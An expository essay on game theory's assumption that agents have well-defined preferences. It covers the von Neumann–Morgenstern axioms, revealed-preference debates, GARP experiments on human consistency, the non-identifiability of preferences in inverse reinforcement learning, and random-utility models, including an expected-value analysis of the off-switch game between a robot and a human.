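# The assumption of well-defined preferences in game theory for multi-agent systems

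## What game theory assumes about the preferences of agents

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one agent's choice depends on what other agents choose. Its founding text is *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Economists have been its main users, but political scientists, biologists and computer scientists have also adopted it. Computer scientists use it to analyse and build multi-agent systems, which are collections of programs, robots or people that act on their own and differ in what they know or want.

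Game theory represents an agent's preferences as a payoff function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome of the game. Using this function assumes that the agent has well-defined preferences. The agent can compare any two outcomes, and its comparisons are not circular. It judges risky prospects in a way that follows from how it values their possible results. It also gives the same answers regardless of how or when someone asks about its preferences. Experiments suggest that people often don't meet these conditions, and many artificial agents now act for people or deal with them, so it matters which parts of the theory depend on which conditions.

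### Games, best replies and equilibrium

Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, a textbook mainly for computer scientists, define a normal-form game as a finite set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff, or utility, function for each player that assigns a real number to every combination of the players' actions. A two-player game can be written as a table of these payoffs.

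The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. The police hold two suspects in separate rooms, and each suspect can cooperate with the other by keeping silent or defect by confessing. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give the game these payoffs:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

One player, Row, picks the row and receives the first number in the cell. The other, Column, picks the column and receives the second.

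A best reply is a strategy that does at least as well for a player as any other, given what the others do. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting, so defecting is her best reply. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so defecting is again her best reply. The table is symmetric, so the same is true for Column. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others', so nobody gains by changing strategy alone. The prisoner's dilemma has exactly one, in which both players defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 each they would get if they both cooperated.

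### Payoffs as a ranking

Row's reasoning used only the order of her four payoffs. She most prefers to defect alone, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating alone. Any four numbers in that order give the same game, so replacing the 4 with 400 would not change the argument.

The numbers represent a preference relation, which specifies for any two outcomes whether the agent considers one at least as good as the other. Strict preference and indifference both follow from this relation. Row strictly prefers one outcome to another if she considers the first at least as good as the second but not the reverse, and she is indifferent if she considers each at least as good as the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), numbers can represent a preference relation over a finite set of outcomes exactly when the relation is complete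 and transitive. Such numbers are called ordinal utilities, and they represent only the order of the outcomes.

Ordinal utilities are enough for the prisoner's dilemma, but they fail once chance is involved, as it must be in many games. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Whichever sides they show, the loser would have done better with the other side, so no pair of actions is an equilibrium. The game does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, which choose among actions at random with fixed probabilities. In this equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time. Game theorists judge a mixed strategy by its expected utility. They multiply the payoff of each combination of actions by each player's probability of choosing their part in it, then add up the results.

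A player's expected payoff depends on the distances between the payoffs as well as their order. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes two hunters who can each go for a deer, which takes both of them to catch, or a hare, which either can catch alone. It assigns 2 to a shared deer, 1 to a hare and 0 to coming home with nothing, and also writes the same ranking as 100, 99 and 1. If the partner goes for the deer with probability 0.8, the first set of numbers gives deer hunting an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, against 1 for the hare, so the best reply is to hunt deer. With the second set, the deer is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 1 = 80.2 and the hare 99, so the best reply is to hunt hare. Payoffs therefore have to measure how much better one outcome is than another if players can use mixed strategies, or if a player is merely unsure what the other will do.

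### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern found a way to get such a measure out of preferences alone. They considered preferences over lotteries, a lottery being a set of outcomes with a probability for each. Shoham and Leyton-Brown state six axioms for an agent's preferences, and in all of them a lottery can itself stand in the place of an outcome:

- Completeness: for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
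- Transitivity: an agent who holds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, holds A at least as good as C.
- Substitutability: an agent who is indifferent between A and B is also indifferent between two lotteries that differ only in offering A in one and B in the other.
- Decomposability: only the final probabilities count. The agent is indifferent between a single draw and a lottery over lotteries, provided both lead to the same outcomes with the same chances.
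- Monotonicity: an agent who prefers A to B, and has to choose between two lotteries over just these two outcomes, prefers the one with the larger chance of A.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy keeps completeness, transitivity and continuity, treats decomposability as a technical background condition, and replaces the rest with independence. Independence requires that an agent's preference between two lotteries stay the same when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Substitutability is the special case in which the agent is indifferent between the two lotteries.

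The axioms differ in how readily people accept them. One argument for transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent with circular preferences would accept one by one, ending up with what it had at the start but less money. Continuity seems odd at first because it implies that people would accept a small enough chance of death for ten dollars, which few would say they would do. Yet, as the encyclopedia's article points out, the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries such a chance.

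### From axioms to numbers

Given the axioms, we can construct an agent's utility function in a few steps. We first pick one of the agent's best outcomes and one of its worst. (If the agent is indifferent among all outcomes, we give them all utility 0 and stop.) To find the utility of an outcome in between, we offer the agent a choice between that outcome for certain and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p.

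When p is 0, the lottery gives the worst outcome, and the agent prefers the sure outcome. When p is 1, it prefers the lottery. By monotonicity, the lottery improves as p rises, and by completeness, the agent can compare the two options at every value of p. We can therefore find where its preference switches by repeatedly halving the interval. The search starts at p = 1/2. If the agent takes the lottery there, the next value is 1/4, and if it then keeps the sure outcome, the next is 3/8. The search converges on the value of p at which the agent switches. Continuity guarantees that the agent is indifferent at that value, which is the utility of the sure outcome.

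It remains to show that the agent ranks lotteries by the probability-weighted average of these numbers, their expected utility. In any lottery over several outcomes, substitutability lets us replace each outcome with the best-or-worst lottery that the agent finds equally good. Every branch of the resulting compound lottery ends in either the best outcome or the worst. The total chance of the best outcome is the sum, over the original outcomes, of each one's probability times its utility, which is the original lottery's expected utility. Decomposability lets the agent treat the compound lottery as a simple lottery with that chance of the best outcome, so that chance is also, by definition, the original lottery's utility. An agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms therefore chooses as though it were maximising expected utility, whether or not it calculates anything.

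The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a numerical example of this method. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4. We can use these utilities to predict choices she hasn't been asked about. A coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam has an expected utility of 1/2 × 3/4 = 0.375, while a lottery with a 40% chance of Cardiff and a 60% chance of Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.4, so she should prefer the second.

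The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff 5 instead, Bangkok must get 4, which is three quarters of the way between them. The coin toss is then worth 2.5 and the other lottery 2.6, so their order is unchanged. In general, if the expected value of u represents an agent's preferences, then so does that of a·u + b for any positive constant a and any constant b, but not that of any other function. Temperature scales are arbitrary in the same way, since Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in both zero and unit.

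The payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma can be read in the same way. Dividing Row's payoffs by four gives 0, 1/4, 3/4 and 1, so the 3 for mutual cooperation means that Row is indifferent between certain mutual cooperation and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of defecting alone and a 1/4 chance of cooperating alone. This is quite a specific claim about Row's preferences, and the textbook argument for defection does not need it. Shoham and Leyton-Brown present the dilemma with two internet users, who each choose whether to run software that slows down when the network is congested. Their payoffs are delays in milliseconds with a minus sign. Each user gets −1 if both slow down and −3 if neither does. If only one slows down, that user gets −4 and the other gets 0. Adding four to every payoff gives Conitzer and Oesterheld's table, so the two games are equivalent, even when mixed strategies are allowed.

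The zero and unit of each player's utility scale can be chosen separately, so sums of payoffs across players have no meaning. Each player ranks mutual cooperation above mutual defection, but the totals of 6 and 2 don't show that cooperation is better overall. Multiplying Row's payoffs by 1,000 and leaving Column's alone would change nobody's preferences, yet the total would then depend almost entirely on Row's payoffs.

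Utility also differs from money. An agent prefers an even chance of two million units of utility or nothing to a certain 999,999, because utilities are defined so that agents prefer the option with the higher expected utility. If the units were dollars, most people would take the certain sum. Payoffs can also reflect concern for others. Shoham and Leyton-Brown call agents self-interested if they act to bring about the states of the world they like, which can include good things happening to others. A suspect who cares about her partner's sentence has different payoffs from one who cares only about her own, and may not be in a prisoner's dilemma.

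### What each part of the assumption does

Completeness and transitivity guarantee that a player with finitely many actions has at least one best reply. If Row has only two actions and cannot rank their results, neither action is at least as good as the other, so neither is a best reply. If she has only three actions and her preferences over their results form a cycle, each action is worse than one of the others, so again there is no best reply.

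Players need more of their ranking of outcomes to choose a strategy in some games than in others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row can see that she should defect by comparing outcomes within each column. She compares defecting alone with mutual cooperation, and mutual defection with cooperating alone. She doesn't need to compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection, although an observer needs that comparison to call the game a dilemma.

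A ranking of outcomes is no longer enough when players use mixed strategies, which spread probability over outcomes in different rows and columns at once. Players then have to compare lotteries, so a central theorem depends on the axioms about them. In 1950 John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may randomise. A player who mixes two actions in such an equilibrium must be indifferent between them, since otherwise she would drop the worse one, and she must also be content with any mixture of the two. Expected utility guarantees both, and it also determines the probabilities. With payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, the two hunters have a mixed equilibrium in which each goes for the deer half the time. With 100, 99 and 1, each has to go for the deer with probability 98/99 to keep the other indifferent. A modeller who ranks the outcomes correctly but gets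 the distances between them wrong can therefore be far off about this equilibrium.

The six axioms concern a single preference relation and don't mention time or how the preferences were elicited, so they don't require preferences to be stable. The modeller assumes stability by using one payoff table for the plan a player makes beforehand, her choice when the moment comes, and what the other player expects of her. In a repeated game, the same table also serves in every round. The other player must know the table to form his expectations. According to the game theorist Myerson (1992), a crucial assumption of the theory is that the model is common knowledge among the players, which means that all of them know it, know that the others know it, and so on. If Row's ranking depended on how somebody described the options to her, Column would have to know the description as well as the ranking before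 he could work out his best reply.

### How computer science took the assumption over

In *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer (2019) wrote that research in artificial intelligence and economics generally assumes that each agent has well-defined preferences over outcomes, well-defined beliefs, and a well-defined identity. The preferences usually come from outside the model, a practice Conitzer traces to an old maxim that economists adopted, *de gustibus non est disputandum* ("there is no arguing about taste").

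The field of multi-agent systems had practical reasons to borrow this. An autonomous agent has to choose the best of its possible actions, often without knowing what will result, and decision theory already explained how to do that. Game theory did the same for several agents that negotiate or coordinate. Parsons and Wooldridge make this case in *An Introduction to Game Theory and Decision Theory*, written for researchers who build such agents. They leave aside where an agent's preferences come from and assume that they are those of its user or owner, adding in a note that economists as a whole give the question very little thought. Parkes and Wellman (2015), in *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, go further and describe the aim of the whole field as building a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of neoclassical economics.

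For a long time, borrowing game theory from economics did little harm. In chess, Go and poker, the rules define winning, so a program's preferences are clear, though making it play well was still hard. Conitzer argues that systems used in the real world have no such rules. For example, a classifier that maximises accuracy can end up discriminating against a group of people. Somebody has to decide what the system should prefer, and the borrowed theory offers little help with that decision.

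### Predicting, advising and designing

Whether it matters that an agent lacks well-defined preferences depends on what one uses game theory for. In *Does Game Theory Work?*, Wooldridge (2012) distinguishes a descriptive interpretation, on which game theorists try to predict what people do, from a normative one, on which they advise people how to act. Stefánsson notes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that economists likewise use expected utility theory both to predict choices under risk and to prescribe them. Builders of artificial agents have added a third use, which is to specify the agents' preferences.

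When game theory is used for prediction, the assumption of well-defined preferences is a claim about people, and evidence can count against it. Myerson defends it as a good first approximation because the axioms are attractive as norms. This is a fairly weak defense, since people often fail to live up to norms they accept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers it unlikely, given the results of laboratory experiments, that the theory's predictions will coincide with its advice. It would be convenient if they did, because a player who expected the others to follow the theory would then have no reason to depart from it herself.

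Game theory is harder to refute by experiment when it is read as advice, because the fact that people break the axioms does not show that they ought to. But the advice depends on the client's preferences. An adviser can tell Row to defect because of how Row ranks the four outcomes. If she has no settled ranking, the adviser has no basis for a recommendation, even if the theory is sound.

Designers can give an agent well-defined preferences by writing a utility function into its program, but that function can lead to bad outcomes when the agent interacts with others. Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example in which two AI agents jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as the lower choice. People want the quality to be high. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus a small bonus, which is 4 for the agent that chose the lower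 number or 2 each if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but either can get 10 by dropping to 6. The other then does better by choosing 5, and this undercutting continues until both choose 0, the only equilibrium, where each gets 2. The service is then worthless, even though both agents have well-defined preferences that are close to those of the people they serve.

A single system often involves all of these uses at once. Shoham and Leyton-Brown open their book with a software agent that shops online for its owner. Its builders have to give it preferences, which should be the owner's, so they must find out what she wants, as an adviser would. The agent also needs to predict what the people and programs on the other side of the market will do, so that it can bid well against them.

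## Whether payoffs describe choices or states of mind

The builders of a shopping agent might learn what its owner wants by studying what she has bought, or by finding out which things she thinks are better than others. Since the 1930s, economists and philosophers have disagreed about whether a preference is anything more than a pattern of choices, and their disagreement also applies to the numbers in a payoff table. On the revealed-preference reading, Row's payoffs of 4 for defecting alone and 3 for mutual cooperation mean that she would choose the first outcome over the second. On the mental reading, they mean that she judges the first outcome better, and this judgement helps to explain her choice.

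### Preferences as a summary of choices

Paul Samuelson began the revealed-preference programme in 1938, when many economists doubted that anyone could measure utility. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes how he set out to derive consumer theory's restrictions on demand from observable choices alone. Samuelson's condition on choices, the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that if a person chooses x when y is available, she never chooses only y from any set that includes both.

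In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman sketches a proof that this axiom is enough to construct a preference relation from a person's choices. Let x count as at least as good as y if she chooses x from some set that contains y. The relation is complete because she has to choose something when x and y are the only options. To show that it is transitive, suppose she has chosen x when y was available, and y when z was available, and is now offered all three. If z is among her choices, the axiom requires that y is too, and if y is, then so is x. She therefore chooses x in every case, which makes x at least as good as z. She always chooses the options ranked highest by this relation, so she acts as though she were maximising something, although the proof doesn't refer to her mental states.

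The game theorist Ken Binmore applies this idea to games, and Lehtinen (2011) quotes and criticises his argument in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*. Binmore asks what Row would do if she knew that Column was going to cooperate. If she would defect, we give her a larger payoff for defecting alone than for mutual cooperation. Binmore concludes that the payoff is larger because she would defect, and he calls the claim that she defects because the payoff is larger the "causal utility fallacy".

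One advantage of treating payoffs as descriptions of choices is that it keeps critics from changing the game partway through an argument. We infer the payoffs from choices that loyalty, spite and fear of revenge have already influenced. Anyone who argues that Row might still cooperate out of loyalty is therefore describing a player with different payoffs.

### Preferences as judgements

*Subjective total comparative evaluations* (Hausman, 2023) defends the mental reading, on which a preference is a judgement that one state of affairs is better than another, taking into account everything the agent considers relevant. A woman who would enjoy an evening with her friends, but stays in because she promised to babysit, prefers to stay in, although in ordinary speech we would say that she preferred to go out and kept her promise anyway. Payoffs on this reading also reflect loyalty and promises,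 but here they describe a judgement that, together with the agent's beliefs, causes her choice.

In "Rational Fools" (1977), Amartya Sen complained that economists use a single ranking to represent a person's interests, her view of what she ought to do, and her actual choices, although a person acting from commitment may knowingly choose what is worse for her. Hausman keeps the single ranking but denies that it measures her interests. For example, a voter can prefer that one party control the Senate while correctly believing that it won't affect her own life.

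Hausman's main objection to the revealed-preference reading is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. At the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead. She is alive and he could still elope with her, but his choice does not show that he prefers death to eloping. Beck also objects that if preferences are just choices, they cannot explain choices. Saying that a diner ordered the falafel because she preferred it would then amount to saying that she ordered it because she ordered it.

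Both objections have answers. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes that a modeller needs to know an agent's beliefs, but only to describe the options. On that view, Romeo chose between dying and living without Juliet, and his preference can still be a pattern in choices described this way. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, argues that revealed preferences explain choices by bringing many of them under one pattern, so the preferences don't have to cause the choices. Thoma's concession seems to me too large for anyone who shares Samuelson's motive, because an observer who has to know what Romeo believed before she can say what he chose isn't working from observable choices alone.

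### What a game needs

The dispute is sharper in game theory than in consumer choice theory because a game requires preferences over outcomes that a player cannot choose between. Hausman (2000) concluded in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference, citing attempts to apply it to games as the most vivid illustration of why.

Hausman's later example comes from *Pride and Prejudice*. Darcy can propose to Elizabeth or not. If he doesn't, each gets a payoff of 2. If he proposes and she accepts, he gets 3 and she gets 1. If she refuses, he gets 1 and she gets 3. Her refusal reveals that she prefers refusing to accepting, but nothing Darcy does can reveal that he would rather she accepted, since that choice is hers. The game is undefined without this preference. Darcy proposes if he expects her to accept, since 3 is more than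 the 2 he gets by not proposing, but not if he expects her to refuse, which would give him only 1.

Reading preferences off play can also give the wrong answer. In a game that Lehtinen describes, the first player goes left or right, and the second player then settles the outcome:

| First player's move | Second player's options | Payoffs (first, second) |
|---|---|---|
| Left | A or D | A: 2, 4; D: 0, 3 |
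| Right | B or C | B: 3, 2; C: 0, 3 |

The second player would choose A after left and C after right, so the first player goes left and gets 2. B is the first player's favourite outcome, and she avoids going right only because she expects the second player to choose C. An observer who inferred from her move that she prefers A to B would therefore be wrong. The second player never gets to choose between A and B.

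Binmore's question about Row was hypothetical, however, and a defender of revealed preference can say that payoffs describe what players would choose if they could. Lehtinen accepts this version, but it gives up what attracted Samuelson to choices, which is that they can be observed. Hausman illustrates the problem with King Charles, who has no say in whether the United States stays in NATO. If we gave him a blue button to keep it in and a red one to take it out, we would need to know what he believed about the buttons to predict which he would press. Our evidence for the prediction would be no better than our evidence about what he prefers. Darcy's preference that Elizabeth accept him is even harder to describe as a hypothetical choice, because if he made the choice, the acceptance would not be hers.

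Binmore also argues that a player who cooperates cannot have been in a prisoner's dilemma, because her choice shows that she has other payoffs. Lehtinen agrees that a rational player defects, but denies that this is true by definition. Row's hypothetical choices are between outcomes she can be sure of, whereas in the game she picks a strategy without knowing what Column will do. To derive defection from those choices, we also need the principle that players avoid a strategy that does worse than another whatever the others do. Hardly anyone would reject that principle, but solving many games requires more debatable ones. Binmore refuses to apply a strict revealed-preference approach to backward induction, the method of solving a game from its last move to its first. If we may assign payoffs after seeing the play, any play in a finite game where everyone sees all earlier moves is compatible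 with backward induction.

Experimenters face the same difficulty. According to Binmore, about half of inexperienced subjects cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. If their play defines their payoffs, the subjects who cooperated were playing some other game, and the result can't count against the theory. Experimenters can assume that players follow a rule such as Nash equilibrium and use their play to measure payoffs, or assume the payoffs and use the play to test the rule, but they can't do both with the same data. To test the rule, they need evidence about preferences from outside the game. Choices made elsewhere can supply that evidence even if choices don't define preferences, as long as they are consistent enough for a utility function to represent them.

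### When choices fit a utility function

Samuelson's weak axiom captured only some of what utility theory implies about consumers. Hendrik Houthakker found a stronger axiom in 1950 that captured the rest, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases.

Suppose an observer records the prices an agent faces on several days and the bundle of goods it buys each day. Bundle x is directly revealed preferred to bundle y if the agent bought x when y cost no more than x. It is revealed preferred to y if a chain of such comparisons leads from x to y. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, requires that if x is revealed preferred to y, the agent never buys y when x costs strictly less. By Afriat's theorem, the purchases satisfy GARP exactly when there is one utility function, increasing in the amount of each good, that every purchase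 maximises within its budget. With ordinary linear budgets, we can always choose this function to be continuous and concave. Concavity means that a mixture of two bundles has at least the corresponding average of their utilities.

An agent buys two goods on each of two days. On the first day the prices are (2, 1) and it buys the bundle (4, 1), meaning four units of the first good and one of the second. On the second day the prices are (1, 2) and it buys (1, 4).

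| | Cost of (4, 1) | Cost of (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, prices (2, 1) | 9 (bought) | 6 |
| Day 2, prices (1, 2) | 6 | 9 (bought) |

On day 1 the agent could have bought (1, 4) and had 3 left over to spend on more of both goods. If more is better, (4, 1) must have a higher utility than (1, 4). By the same argument, the choice on day 2 implies that (1, 4) has a higher utility than (4, 1). So the choices violate GARP, and no increasing utility function fits them.

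Suppose instead that the agent buys (7, 1) on day 2, which also costs 9. That bundle would have cost 15 on day 1, more than the agent spent, so the two choices do not conflict. If a and b are the amounts of the two goods, one utility function that fits both choices is the smaller of 2a + b and a + 2b + 3. On day 1, no affordable bundle has a utility above 9, and (4, 1) reaches 9. On day 2, no affordable bundle has a utility above 12, and (7, 1) reaches 12.

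GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so economists often report how badly an agent fails. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index is the largest fraction e for which the conflicts disappear when we multiply every budget by e before comparing bundles. In the original example, each budget is 9 and the rejected bundle costs 6. As long as 9e is more than 6, the agent still turns down a strictly cheaper bundle on both days. The conflict disappears when e falls to 6/9, so the index is 2/3. We can treat the agent as a maximiser only if we allow that it may be wasting up to a third of its money. A trader who bought each bundle at prices where it cost 6 and sold it to the agent at prices where it cost 9 would make a profit of 6 on sales of 18.

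Without the assumption that more is better, a utility function that gives every bundle the same value fits any set of purchases, since an agent that is indifferent to everything always gets the best it can. The assumption also lets us draw conclusions about options that were not offered. *GARP for Kids* (Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, 2001), a study of children choosing between bundles of two goods, uses it this way. If a child turns down (4, 2) for another bundle, she must also prefer that bundle to (3, 2), even if nobody offered her (3, 2).

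### How consistent people are

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested GARP on 1,182 adults from a Dutch household panel designed to represent the country's Dutch-speaking population. In each of 25 rounds, a line on a computer screen showed the possible ways of dividing points between two accounts, and the subject picked a spot on it. The computer then selected one of the accounts, with equal chances, and only the points in that account counted. The slope of the line, which set the relative price of points in the two accounts, varied at random from round to round. At the end, the computer picked one round, and the subject received a quarter of a euro for each point earned in it.

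The average efficiency index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a subject's violations. Violations are less likely with some sets of budgets than with others, so Choi and colleagues compared this figure with the average for 25,000 simulated subjects who chose at random. That average was 0.659, and every simulated subject violated GARP. Among the real subjects, 45.2% scored above 0.95, a common though arbitrary threshold for being close enough to maximising utility. Most were much more consistent than chance, but only 22.8% had no violations.

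Budgets had to shrink by 3.3 percentage points more for low-income subjects than for high-income ones to make their choices consistent, and by 5.1 points more for older subjects than for younger ones. Among households with similar incomes and education, those whose finances were managed by someone who scored one standard deviation higher on the index had 15–19% more wealth. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the index measures more than skill at using a computer mouse.

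Consistency is a fairly weak standard, however. A subject who puts every point in the first account in every round scores a perfect 1, although she often buys the more expensive account when the cheaper one has the same chance of paying out. To catch such choices, Choi and colleagues combined each subject's decisions with their mirror image, with the accounts swapped, and the average index fell to 0.733. GARP also tests only for a complete and transitive ranking, so a subject can pass and still violate independence, which expected utility requires.

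*Giving According to GARP* (Andreoni and Miller, 2002) applied the same test to generosity. In the experiment, 176 students divided tokens between themselves and an anonymous stranger. A token could be worth more to one person than to the other, so the price of giving the stranger a point ranged from a quarter of a point to four points. Most students faced eight such budgets and the rest faced eleven. Only 18 violated any of the revealed-preference axioms, and three of those scored below 0.95 on the efficiency index. Random choosers would have violated the axioms 78.1% of the time with eight budgets and 94.7% of the time with eleven.

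Some subjects' choices fitted a simple utility function exactly. About 23% kept everything, as if their utility were their own payoff. Another 14% always equalised the two payoffs, as if their utility were the smaller payoff, and 6% gave every token to whoever would get more from it, as if their utility were the sum of the payoffs. So a modeller who finds people cooperating when defecting would earn them more money need not conclude that they are irrational.

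These results come from simple decisions with two goods, and people may choose less consistently when there are more. Andreoni and Miller cite an experiment by Reinhard Sippel in which subjects chose among eight goods and 95% of them violated GARP. In Andreoni and Miller's own experiment, no one responded to the subjects' decisions. They leave open whether preferences shift with features of a game such as its rules, framing or the players' anonymity.

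### Behaviour that fits any preferences

Choices can violate GARP only because the observer has already decided what the options are and what counts as more of a good. If the agent made its second purchase on a cold day, we could describe that day's bundles as different goods from those of the first day, and the two purchases would no longer conflict. We could also keep the utility function and attribute the conflict to mistakes by the agent. With enough freedom to redescribe the options or assume mistakes, we could reconcile any behaviour with any preferences.

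*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a version of this claim. The paper starts from inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring the reward function behind an agent's behaviour. It represents a human as a reward function and a planner. The planner contains all the human's skill, biases and mistakes, and it turns any reward function into a policy, a rule that specifies an action for every situation. An observer who knows the whole policy still has to split it into planner and reward. The paper shows that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy.

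Scientists usually deal with such freedom by preferring the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Any such description also yields the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Three absurd explanations come close to this minimum:

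- The human wants nothing and follows the policy regardless.
- The human gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what the policy prescribes at each moment, and maximises it perfectly.
- The human gets a penalty for doing what the policy prescribes, and perfectly minimises reward.

A realistic account of someone's goals and biases is longer than any of these. It is also about as long as an account in which the person has the opposite goals and pursues them in the opposite way. The argument about simplicity isn't fully formal, since program length depends on the programming language and one can contrive a language in which the realistic account is shortest. But it's hard to see why a reasonable language would favour the realistic account so heavily.

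If Row cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma, she may care about Column, or she may want the shortest prison sentence and reason badly. More observations of her behaviour would not settle which, because both explanations would fit even if the observer knew what she would do in every situation. Her answers to questions are also behaviour, and they help only if we assume that she tends to tell the truth.

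### A rational player with the wrong utility

A modeller who wants to keep game theory's assumption that players are rational can represent their mistakes in the utility function. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) does this for a game between a robot and a human. The robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or let the human decide whether it should proceed. It aims to do what is best for the human, but doesn't know whether the action is good for her. The human knows, but sometimes makes the wrong decision.

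Wängberg and colleagues model a human who chooses correctly with probability p as a perfectly rational player whose utility function is u with probability p and −u otherwise. With only two options, choosing the worse one is the same as maximising −u, so the two descriptions predict the same behaviour. This is a simple random utility model, in which each choice maximises a utility that varies at random between choices.

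Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, while switching off is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. If the robot instead defers to a human who judges the action correctly with probability p, it gains 10 when the action is good and she allows it, and loses 10 when the action is bad and she fails to stop it. The expected value of deferring is 6p − 4(1 − p) = 10p − 4, so deferring is better than acting when p is above 0.6. If the human is right 90% of the time, deferring is worth 5.

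A model can represent a human's mistakes by sometimes giving her the utility function −u instead of u. This is acceptable on the revealed-preference reading, because −u correctly summarises her mistaken choices. But it is false as a description of her mind, because it makes her and the robot opponents in a zero-sum game, when she never wants the robot to harm her. This method also works only when there are two options. Someone who mistakenly picks the second best of three maximises neither u nor −u, so the modeller would need further utility functions.

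This is a small case of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. A human with utility u who is right 90% of the time behaves exactly like a human with utility −u who is right 10% of the time. The robot can learn her utility from her decisions only if it already has some belief about how reliable she is. It could tell the two apart if it believed she is right more often than not, but her decisions alone cannot justify that belief.

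Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as a mistake, and observation alone cannot establish them. People evidently make them all the time, since they judge one another irrational and often agree in these judgments. Choi and colleagues assumed that subjects cared only about how many points they might win and kept the same preferences for 25 rounds. Andreoni and Miller assumed in their main test that more money for either person was never worse, then checked this by letting some subjects destroy part of both people's earnings. Of those subjects, 23% had preferences that broke the assumption, which suggests envy or spite.

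A modeller can also require that a utility function fitted to one set of choices predict others. This rules out functions that merely restate the choices already observed. Andreoni and Miller used their estimated utility functions to predict giving in other studies, with some success. Binmore doubts that the same would work for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Subjects change their behaviour markedly as they gain experience, so a function fitted to a beginner's choices would fail to predict that person's later choices.

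## Noise: stable preferences behind unreliable choices

When a person's choices conflict, a modeller can still assume that the person has a single, stable utility function and that random error disturbs each choice. The human in Wängberg and colleagues' off-switch game makes mistakes in this way, and each mistake is equally likely however much utility it loses her. Psychologists and economists usually assume instead that people make a mistake less often the more utility it would lose them.

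### Random utility and the logit rule

The idea goes back to psychologists who asked subjects which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace it to Thurstone in 1927 and Luce in 1959. Subjects seldom went wrong when one light was much brighter, but their answers became more random as the difference shrank. Economists replaced brightness with utility, so that choices become more random as the options get closer in utility.

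In the random utility models they use, a random shock raises or lowers each option's fixed utility at every choice, and the person takes the option with the highest total. If the shocks are independent draws from one particular distribution, the extreme value distribution, her choices follow the logit rule. Offered two options with utilities u₁ and u₂, she takes the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−λ(u₁ − u₂))).

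λ measures her precision. When λ is 0, she ignores the utilities and takes each option half the time. As λ grows, her chance of taking the better option approaches 1. When λ is 1, her chance of taking the better option is 52% if it is better by 0.1, 73% if it is better by 1, and 88% if it is better by 2.

A person like this sometimes makes circular choices although her preferences are transitive. Suppose A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, λ is 1, and she compares each pair once. The chance that her three choices form a circle is about 13%. If she repeated each comparison many times, she would usually choose A over B, B over C, and A over C, so an observer with enough data could still recover the ranking.

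The observer could even recover the distances between the utilities. If a person chooses A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time, the logit formula implies that A's lead over C is twice its lead over B. If she never erred, the observer would learn only that she chooses A over both. Von Neumann and Morgenstern needed lotteries to measure such distances. Here the observer can measure them from the errors, provided the logit rule is right about how errors depend on utility.

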